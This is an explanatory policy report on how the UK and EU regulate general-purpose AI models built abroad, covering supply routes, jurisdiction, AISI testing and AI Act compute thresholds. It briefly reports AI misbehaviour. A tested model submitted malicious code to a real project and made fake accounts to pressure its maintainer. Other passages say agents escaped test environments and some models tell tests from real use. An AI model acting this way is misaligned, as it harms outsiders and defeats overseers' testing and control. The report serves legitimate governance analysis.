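# Regulating frontier general-purpose AI models developed in other countries

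## General-purpose models, narrow systems and the ways a foreign model reaches users

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many distinct tasks competently and that companies can build into many products. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek's chatbot all run on such models. The same model can draft a letter, translate it, write a computer program and explain a blood test. People in most countries use these models, but only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, develop the best ones.

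Most governments have to deal with AI models developed under another country's laws. They can pass their own laws about these models, and some have, but the company that trained the model, the engineers who could alter it and often the computers that run it are abroad. How much a government can do depends a good deal on the route by which the model reaches users, and on which people or companies along that route are in the government's own country.

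### How a general-purpose model differs from a narrow system

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading chest X-rays or scoring loan applications. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems are usually built. Developers start from the task and collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a past loan applicant's details and whether that applicant repaid. Training adjusts the system until it reproduces those answers, in the hope that it will also be right about new applicants. A developer who wants a system for another task usually starts from scratch.

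The developer of a general-purpose model starts without any such task. The usual method is self-supervision, in which the training data supply both the question and the answer. For a language model, the training program hides words in a passage of text and adjusts the model until it predicts the missing words well. To do this across a vast range of text, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which it can also use to summarise, translate, code and do much else that nobody specifically trained it to do. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the model uses the same weights for all of these tasks.

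Other companies can then adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can do this without knowing how the original developer built the model, and the developer may not know it is happening. With a narrow system, the developer and customer often work together and can both foresee what might go wrong. With a general-purpose model, the same weights may be used to screen job applicants in one product and write children's stories in another, and these uses raise quite different worries. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model itself is a poor target for regulation and that most rules should apply to particular uses, but that the few companies that develop such models should not escape responsibility for harm.

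General-purpose models are also harder to test than narrow systems. To check a loan-scoring system, an evaluator holds back some examples from training, runs the system on them and counts the errors. Someone else can repeat the test and should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single right answer to check against, so evaluators write sets of questions meant to test abilities such as reasoning. These questions often bear little resemblance to the work people give the model. A different prompt or a round of fine-tuning can also change the results.

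The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, adds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. A developer may therefore release a model without knowing everything it can do. A regulator in another country, who has seen neither the training nor the internal tests, will normally know less.

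The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is blurry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among systems with superhuman performance at a single task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to various problems. Any law that treats general-purpose models separately has to settle cases like this one.

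### Capability, generality and the frontier

A model can do many kinds of task without doing them well. Morris and colleagues proposed a framework that rates the range of tasks a system can do separately from how well it does them compared with people. Under this framework, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is extremely capable but extremely narrow. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the framework to rate it as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places it one level lower, at "virtuoso", which corresponds to the top one per cent of skilled adults.

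LLaMA-7B, a small language model that Meta released in February 2023, is the reverse case. It can attempt almost any task that a user can put into words, but it does many of them poorly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. LLaMA-7B scores 96, OpenAI's GPT-4, released less than three weeks later, scores 126, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. All three are general-purpose models, but they differ greatly in capability.

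A single score also hides how uneven a model's abilities can be. Leading models in early 2026 could answer expert-level science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so the frontier moves whenever somebody releases a better one. It has been moving faster since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, appeared. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models' capability scores rose by 6 points a year before then and have risen by 14 points a year since. This affects any regulation that uses a fixed capability threshold. GPT-4 was the frontier in March 2023, but a threshold set at its level that year would by August 2025 have covered gpt-oss-120b, which scores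 about 141 and whose weights OpenAI published that month for anyone to download.

### Where frontier models come from

Between March 2023 and June 2026, 18 models ranked first on the index when they came out. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic 3 and Google DeepMind 2, according to Epoch AI's data, which run to 1 September 2026. The error ranges of the top few models overlap, so the index shows which companies are at the front more reliably than which one leads in a given month.

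An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data to December 2025, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, although its table lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The lag has continued in 2026, but it is at the short end of that range. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scores 157 on Epoch's index, a level that an American model first passed in March.

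Other measures make the race look closer. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. These findings conflict with Epoch's less than they seem to, because Stanford measures the gap in scores rather than time, and a lead of a few per cent can still take months to close. The two do disagree about DeepSeek-R1, which never reached the top of Epoch's index.

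Looser counts bring in a few more countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports on "notable" models, a hand-picked set that includes models of historical interest and much-cited ones as well as record-holders. Its figures for 2025 are these:

| Country or territory | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 50 |
| China | 30 |
| South Korea | 5 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | 1 each |

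A model with authors in two countries can count twice. Companies produced over 90% of the models in the set, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12), Alibaba (11) and Anthropic (7).

Money and computing power explain much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The specialised chips are also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined.

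Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report on Australia's position, states without qualification that only the United States and China develop frontier AI. Whether China counts depends on how many months a developer can lag behind the leading models and still be considered at the frontier. For nearly every other country, this makes little difference because the model is foreign either way.

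*Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, distinguishes developers from deployers. A developer trains a model and decides how to release it. A deployer uses a model, or a product that contains one, in its own work. The paper extends the distinction to countries and estimates that there are perhaps two to four genuine "developer states", while most of the rest are "deployer states". A company that fine-tunes a model heavily enough starts to look like a developer itself, but the distinction is still clear enough to separate a model's home country, whose government has direct legal power over the developer, from a country of use, where people use the model or feel its effects.

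### Five routes into a country

The simplest route is the developer's own app or website. When somebody in Nairobi types a question, it travels to computers that the developer owns or rents, perhaps on another continent, and the answer comes back. No Kenyan company need be involved. If the developer has a subsidiary in Kenya or a local representative (a person or firm it appoints to deal with regulators), the government can send an order there. Otherwise it has to turn to businesses that carry the service, such as an app store with a local office or the internet providers, which can block an address. These businesses can make the app harder to get, but they cannot change how the model behaves. The government can also tell its own civil servants not to use the service.

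A domestic company may instead connect its own software to the model through an API, which sends requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. This was the most common way of releasing notable models in 2025, with Stanford HAI listing 45 of 95 under "API access". Suppose a Portuguese insurer builds a claims assistant this way. The insurer is the deployer, and because it has an address, a licence and a bank account in Portugal, a regulator can order it to test the assistant, keep records, tell customers that they are dealing with a machine or stop using it. The regulator cannot usefully order the insurer to retrain the model, because the insurer never holds the weights. Merchant stresses that the foreign developer or cloud company keeps the weights and can therefore restrict access, so the insurer can lose its assistant through a decision made abroad as well as one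 made in Lisbon.

Organisations often end up with a general-purpose model without seeking one, because business software companies build these models into products their customers already have. Hacker and colleagues give Salesforce and SAP as examples. A hospital might find an AI assistant in its records system after an update. The government can give orders to the hospital, and usually to the software company's local sales office, but the software company may itself be foreign, with the model's developer one step further up the supply chain. The hospital can switch the feature off if the vendor allows it, but it may have no way to find out which model the feature uses.

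Assigning blame along such a chain is difficult. Wang and colleagues compare a model developer to a firm that supplies a part for somebody else's machine. American product liability law generally holds the supplier liable only if the part is defective or the supplier substantially participated in integrating it. Applying that rule requires a court to distinguish the part from the machine, which is often impossible after a model has been fine-tuned and integrated into a product.

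Users can run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, without any connection to the developer. If a university downloads the file and runs it on its own machines, the developer receives no requests and may not know that the university is using the model. The government can give orders to the university, to any other person or company that runs a copy and to domestic websites that host the file. An order to the developer would not affect copies already in circulation, even if the developer obeyed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run it where no one is monitoring.

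The same independence protects users from a sudden cut-off, though Merchant warns that they still depend on developers continuing to publish good models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months.

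The last route needs no user in the country. An AI agent is a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight, for instance by operating a web browser or running commands on a computer. A person in one country could tell an agent to break into the network of a company in a second country, while the model behind the agent runs in a data centre in a third. The second country's government can order the company and its internet and hosting providers to close the account, repair the software, keep the logs and report what happened. But the person who gave the instruction and the model's developer are both abroad. On the other four routes, a government can at least regulate the person who chose to use the model, whereas here that person is beyond its reach. An agent's autonomy also gives humans less chance to step in before it does harm.

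### Making a law and enforcing it

A state's power to make law and its power to enforce it have different limits. International law often allows a state to legislate about conduct abroad when the conduct has a real connection with the state, as when a foreign company sells to its residents. The EU's AI Act does this. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act's duties fall on a developer based elsewhere if it makes its model available in the EU, directly or through others. Hacker and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law and to market rules around the world that work in the same way.

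Enforcement means searching an office, seizing money, shutting down a service or arresting somebody, and a state can normally do these things only on its own territory. Its officers need the other state's consent to act abroad. If a regulator fines a foreign developer with no office, staff or bank account in the country, the fine may be valid but the regulator may have no way to collect it. It can ask the home country for help, but without a treaty the home country is generally free to decline. Hacker and colleagues see this as the main weakness of small states, which usually cannot reach the people responsible or their assets. They recommend that such states concentrate on local deployers, whom they can compel. This works for deployers such as insurers and hospitals, but it helps less with apps that people download themselves and hardly at all with agents operating from abroad.

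Any state can close its market to foreign models, but a state with more customers has more leverage over developers. Smith and colleagues note that American companies could escape the AI Act by never offering their models in the EU, but think the large ones are unlikely to stay away for good. A developer in California may therefore comply with a European rule that European officials could not enforce there.

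Some governments try to regulate more of the supply chain by requiring companies to keep data or computers inside the country. This gives the regulator a local operation it can give orders to, but a foreign government may also have authority over the company that runs it. Merchant observes that American companies run most of the new data centres in Australia, which gives the US government "jurisdictional hooks" in them. Australia has power over the local operation and the United States over the parent company, so if the two gave contradictory orders, Australia's might not prevail.

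When people describe a foreign model as "outside national jurisdiction", they mean that it is under another country's jurisdiction. OpenAI is subject to American law and DeepSeek to Chinese law. Every downloaded copy is on a machine in some country, and whoever sets an agent to work is in some country too. The hard cases tend to involve too many legal systems rather than too few. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Europeans' personal data, probably in breach of EU law, which someone other than the developer then fine-tunes for a local purpose. It is unclear how a European regulator should treat the person who fine-tuned the model, who had no part in the original training.

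## The United Kingdom: why regulate the developers of general-purpose models

In its February 2024 response to a public consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT) explained why the developers of the most capable general-purpose models would eventually need rules of their own. Nearly three years later, Britain still has no such rules. It relies on developers, most of them American, to voluntarily let a government institute test their models.

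The government of the day was reluctant to regulate AI. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields without new law. DSIT kept to that approach for the large majority of AI systems but made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose AI", by which it meant frontier models.

### Why single out the developers

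DSIT's first point was that a fault in a general-purpose model can cause harm in unrelated sectors. If a hospital and a recruitment firm both automate some of their work with the same biased model, patients and job applicants may both suffer discrimination. A fault in a program that only reads chest X-rays would affect only radiology.

Every product built on a general-purpose model inherits the faults in the model's weights. Other faults arise later, when a company writes poor instructions for the model or connects it to the wrong database, and these affect only that company's product. The argument for regulating developers therefore supports making them responsible for some faults, but not for everything that goes wrong in products built on their models.

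DSIT also argued that no single regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Competition and Markets Authority deals with competition and consumer protection, and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, deals with medical devices. DSIT accepted that some regulators can already act against developers within their own remits. But a developer can offer a model directly to the public while other companies build it into an almost limitless range of products, and some of the risks may fall outside every regulator's remit.

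A gap between regulators does not by itself justify new duties for developers, because Parliament could instead widen a regulator's remit, or the regulators could work together more closely. DSIT was already trying closer coordination, with a steering committee and £10 million to improve the regulators' understanding of AI.

DSIT's stronger argument is about who can find and repair a fault. British regulators mostly apply existing law to the organisations that deploy AI, but DSIT thought these organisations may be badly placed to identify, assess or mitigate the risks. For example, a customer who uses a model through an API sees only its answers.

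Deployers can still test a model for their own purposes. An insurer can run its claims assistant on a few hundred old claims and see how often it gets them wrong, which is most of what the insurer needs to know. But the insurer will not discover that the same model is good at writing malicious software, and has no particular reason to check. Someone should check for such capabilities, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

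DSIT also thought that narrow systems were more likely to have an effective regulator already. The MHRA can order the manufacturer of an unsafe medical device to withdraw it, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. That power suits software sold to hospitals for reading X-rays much better than it suits a general chatbot, even though a patient can upload an X-ray to the chatbot and ask what it shows.

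DSIT noted that narrow models can also be dangerous, since criminals could use one designed for drug discovery to create harmful compounds. It left open the possibility of separate rules for narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. Its argument for focusing on general-purpose models is mainly that they are both widely used and hard to assign to a regulator.

DSIT therefore concluded that the developers of these models "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities". It proposed that any future law should cover only the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government would decide which models were in scope by combining training compute with tests of dangerous capabilities, and would adjust the thresholds as the technology advanced. The duties might include disclosing information about training data, managing risks and acting against misuse or unfair bias. DSIT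 did not settle how a regulator would enforce these duties, or whether some capabilities should trigger limits on publishing a model's weights.

### A recruitment tool built on a foreign model

DSIT illustrated the problem with a fictional case. Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm, buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool from a British company called Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool shortlists candidates from their application forms. It rejects a clearly suitable candidate, the recruiting manager cannot give her a satisfactory explanation, and she brings a discrimination claim. The tool turns out to discriminate. Quantum built it on a powerful general-purpose model that a developer outside the UK had trained on biased employment data.

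The accountancy firm is the easiest of the three companies to hold liable. The law commonly places liability on the last company in the chain, and DSIT noted that equality law can be difficult to apply to the others. The firm is also subject to data protection law, and the ICO could take action if the firm had handled the candidate's personal data unfairly or unlawfully.

Yet the firm did not train the model and cannot alter it. It can stop using the tool, or compare the people shortlisted with those who applied. But a firm that hires four accountants a year might wait a long time to see a pattern.

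Quantum is better placed to notice the problem. It chose the model, it can test the tool on applications to many different employers, and it could correct for the bias or switch to another model. But according to DSIT, Quantum would be liable only in limited circumstances. It might count as the accountancy firm's agent under equality law, or its contract might oblige it to comply with that law. Otherwise the candidate could try to prove negligence by showing that Quantum owed her a duty of care and breached it, causing foreseeable damage. If she won, she could at least enforce the judgment, because Quantum is in Britain.

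The foreign developer introduced the bias and is the only one of the three that could retrain the model to remove it, but it faces the least legal risk from the candidate. It had no dealings with her and has probably never heard of Count Your Pennies. A negligence claim can in principle extend along the supply chain, but the further a company is from the person harmed, the harder it is likely to be to show that it owed her a duty of care. DSIT also warned in a footnote that "some laws only apply to actors based in the UK", without saying which.

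If a statute binds only companies based in Britain, British courts can't enforce it against a developer in California. Parliament can often avoid this by extending the statute to foreign suppliers, as the EU did in its AI Act. DSIT said it would continue to assess the "need for extraterritorial reach" if it moved towards binding rules.

If the developer were based in Leeds, laws limited to British companies would apply to it and the candidate could sue it more easily, but equality law would still tend to apply only to the accountancy firm. A British law on developers would therefore have to create a duty that they do not clearly have now and extend it to developers abroad.

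DSIT was worried about businesses as well as the candidate. If the accountancy firm is held responsible for faults it cannot see or repair, it may decide not to buy the tool. The developer, meanwhile, has little incentive to fix the model.

The cause of the bias would be harder to establish in a real dispute than in DSIT's example, which states that it came from the foreign developer's training data. Quantum might equally have introduced it by fine-tuning the model on one client's past hiring decisions, or by instructing it to look for people who resemble the current staff. The companies would probably blame one another, and a court might be unable to separate the model from the product, as Wang and colleagues warn. Requiring developers to disclose information about their training data would help to identify the cause, even if Parliament did not change the rules on liability.

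### The case for regulating uses

The same document contains much of the case against singling out models. DSIT chose to regulate most AI by its use because, it argued, the level of risk depends on where and how people use it. An invented fact does little harm in a bedtime story but may do a great deal in a prescription, so a single standard for the model would be too strict for the story or too lax for the prescription. A regulator of models in general would also lack a medical regulator's knowledge of what error rate doctors can tolerate.

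Regulating uses is also easier for a country that imports its models, because the deployers are in the country. If Count Your Pennies knows that it will pay for any discrimination, it has a reason to demand guarantees from Quantum, which then has a reason to demand them from the developer. Responsibility can then pass up the chain by contract, without the government having to deal with the foreign company, but this depends on bargaining power. A small firm buying off-the-shelf software has very little, and Quantum may not have much more when only a handful of companies sell the best models.

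Ministers now also emphasise the risk of losing access to foreign models. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight and should avoid measures that make American systems harder to obtain, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Access also matters to the government's own work. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October that officials in two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

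Some evidence suggests that developers do hold models back. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that compared releases in Europe with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes the British delays to "regulatory friction".

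The figures do not show that a British law on frontier developers would do much harm. The UK had no such law, so its 7% must have other causes, which could include data protection rules or a company's commercial priorities. The EU has one, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. Averages could still mislead, since losing one outstanding model for six months might matter more than losing several ordinary ones.

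A country can also lose access to advanced models without passing any law. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a July 2026 hearing at which the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models "in recent weeks". British regulation did not cause the delay, which happened despite Britain's restraint in regulating.

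More fundamentally, regulating uses works only when the user operates openly and has something to lose, which is true of a hospital but not of a fraudster. Hacking is already a crime in Britain, but the hacker may be abroad or impossible to identify. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for help with crimes like these, close suspicious accounts or postpone a release until its safeguards improve, and no British deployer can do these things for everybody else.

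The same problem arises with AI agents that exceed their instructions. Agents have already broken out of test environments and got into government systems, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the same group of MPs under their committee's new name, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Even the person who started such an agent may not have intended the harm, so a rule about permitted uses would not have required that person to do anything differently.

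Regulating how AI is used therefore makes most sense in recruitment, lending and medicine, provided that developers give their customers enough information to comply. For hacking, weapons and AI agents that escape human control, there are few parties besides the developer that a government could usefully regulate. DSIT listed such dangers in 2024, but its main examples were about bias, where its case for regulating developers is weakest.

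Rules for developers have limits too, because they can do little about open-weight models already in circulation. The committee points out that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, and expects these to spread widely because of their low cost. A duty to test such models before release could help, but only if the foreign developer complied.

### Testing by agreement

The government asked developers to cooperate while it considered a law. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the science secretary wrote to seven frontier AI companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Leading developers also pledged to give a new government body, the AI Safety Institute, priority access to their models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has more than 100 technical specialists.

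Before and after a model's release, AISI's staff test what the model can do, including whether it could help with serious crimes, and how robust its safeguards are. DSIT decided at the outset that AISI would not certify any model as safe, because it was unclear whether the available techniques could support such a verdict. If the tests reveal a dangerous capability, AISI can discuss remedies with the developer and alert the rest of the government.

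AISI is not a regulator and cannot order the developer to do anything. The committee warns that under a voluntary arrangement AISI cannot count on seeing new models early, hearing about incidents or getting a company to act on safety concerns that the company does not share. A developer could refuse to hand over a model, or release it despite AISI's objections, without breaking any law on frontier AI. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act gives the European Commission binding powers to evaluate such models. AISI can download and test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, as its American counterpart CAISI has done with Chinese models, but only once everyone else can download it too.

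AISI's access to models before release has been uncertain from early on. Computer Weekly reported that in May 2024 the Commons science committee voiced concern about reports that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, despite the Bletchley pledges. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

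The arrangement was still working that autumn, but ministers had needed to discuss it with the US government as well as with the companies. If the US government objected to foreigners testing models early, an American developer might be unable to give them access even if it was willing.

Two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). A finding like this gives the government some warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, and a bank or hospital checking its own chatbot would be unlikely to discover it.

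In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The test went further than AISI intended. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said that no harm resulted. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation in October, and Anthropic called the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty.

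The incident shows why testers want to watch models carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. It also shows that testing can itself endanger outsiders. AISI could investigate the incident, and the public could learn about it, partly because it occurred in AISI's own test. If a similar incident occurred inside a company, no British law on frontier AI would require the company to report it. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any statutory power to obtain models or halt their deployment.

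### Where the promised law stands

In 2024 DSIT predicted that every country would eventually need to legislate, but it set conditions for doing so in Britain. Ministers would have to conclude that existing safeguards and legal powers were inadequate, and that they could not count on all relevant companies to honour voluntary commitments. They would also need to be confident that a law would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation or competition.

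The Conservative government that set these conditions lost power in July 2024. Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. A member of the House of Lords later welcomed a commitment about the scope of "the promised legislation" in a debate (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*), but the law did not follow.

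Pressure for regulation grew during 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, which had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October ministers were presenting Britain as a world leader on AI regulation but struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

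The closest the UK has come to a binding rule for developers is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The government tabled the amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details are to follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

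Elle Smith reads the new clause much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause, and the secondary legislation may be narrower than she fears.

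If her reading is right, the clause would combine the two approaches. A British energy company's use of a model would make the foreign developer subject to the law, with duties concerning the model itself. The clause would not help the rejected job applicant, because an accountancy firm is not an essential service. It might not cover a model that a criminal uses from abroad, unless an essential service in Britain also used that model. If the developer had no assets in Britain, the government might find it easier to stop the energy company from using the model than to collect a penalty.

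A general law on frontier developers looks further away. The committee reported on 18 November that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance. It recommended several measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. In a BBC interview on 6 December, Reynolds rejected a new law. He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, as Constantin reports. He argued that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

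By then some of DSIT's conditions looked close to being met. Narayan had told Parliament in October that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess and manage the risks of their own models, and AISI had had to keep negotiating its access. But Constantin reports that officials also feared AISI might lose its early access to American models if the government created a regulator. These officials saw the fragility of voluntary cooperation as a reason not to legislate, although DSIT had treated weak cooperation as grounds for legislation in 2024.

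Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Taken literally, this is wrong because, as Byrne pointed out, Parliament can make rules for any model sold in Britain. Reynolds's more serious claim is that developers might respond by withholding their best models. That is possible, and they would lose fewer customers by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. But they would still lose money and goodwill. Their response would also depend on what the law required, since a duty to report serious incidents would give them much less reason to leave than a power to block releases.

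Britain also has more legal power over developers than this debate suggests. The committee describes the American and Chinese firms that develop most of the leading models as beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. British courts can give orders to companies and staff in London. An order to change a model in California would be harder to enforce, and an American parent company could move work elsewhere if it disliked the rules.

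For now the government is concentrating on international agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The committee also wants an international convention on AI safety, though not as a substitute for domestic legislation. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could help to secure a convention in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

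## The EU AI Act: which models and which foreign developers it covers

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law regulating developers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on any developer whose model is on the EU market, including developers in the United States and China. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

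The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, EUbusiness reports.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the thresholds and main duties for general-purpose models stayed the same. Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although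 they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products, regardless of how the developer releases it. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

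Companies cannot easily tell from the Act's definition whether a model is general-purpose, so the Commission added a simpler test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The Commission gives most weight to language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

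The test is only indicative. A speech-to-text model might be trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and still not be general-purpose, because it does only one thing. A chess program or weather model trained with as much compute fails the test because it generates neither language nor pictures. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

AlphaFold 3 falls on the narrow side of this line because its uses are all in one area of science, though someone could argue that it is an exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives AlphaFold as an example of a model that is not general-purpose.

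### Systemic risk

The Act imposes extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the category is close to what people ordinarily mean by frontier models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, a hundred times the compute threshold in the test for general-purpose models.

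The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A company in California may therefore have to notify the Commission about a model before it finishes training it.

A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, for example by submitting benchmark results showing that it is well behind the leading models. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the evidence. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk, because it regards safeguards as part of what the Act requires of a developer with a high-risk model rather than a reason to exempt the model.

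The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, only if it has new reasons. If a developer fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the developer.

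### Calculating training compute

A common way to estimate the training compute of a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. To predict the next token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters after each prediction takes about four more operations per parameter.

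Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released that December, used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute is about a third of the threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small share of them for any one token. The formula is meant to count operations, and inactive parameters add none, so using the full number would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model well over the threshold.

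By the same formula, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, slightly more text than Meta used for a model 405 times as large. Small models therefore reach the threshold only if their developers train them on very large amounts of text.

These calculations leave out later training. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer has to keep adding the compute it uses to the model's total. A model that starts below 10²⁵ FLOP can cross the threshold months after its release.

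Outsiders can do this arithmetic for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers published the figures. Developers of leading closed models generally do not publish them, and OpenAI disclosed neither number for GPT-4. Smith and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Commission believed GPT-4 was above the threshold and that Google's Gemini might be. They also noted that a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European one. Llama 3.1 was above the European threshold but below the American one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

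### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is useful to a regulator because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training the model. Benchmark results are available only after training, and people disagree about which benchmarks matter. But the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

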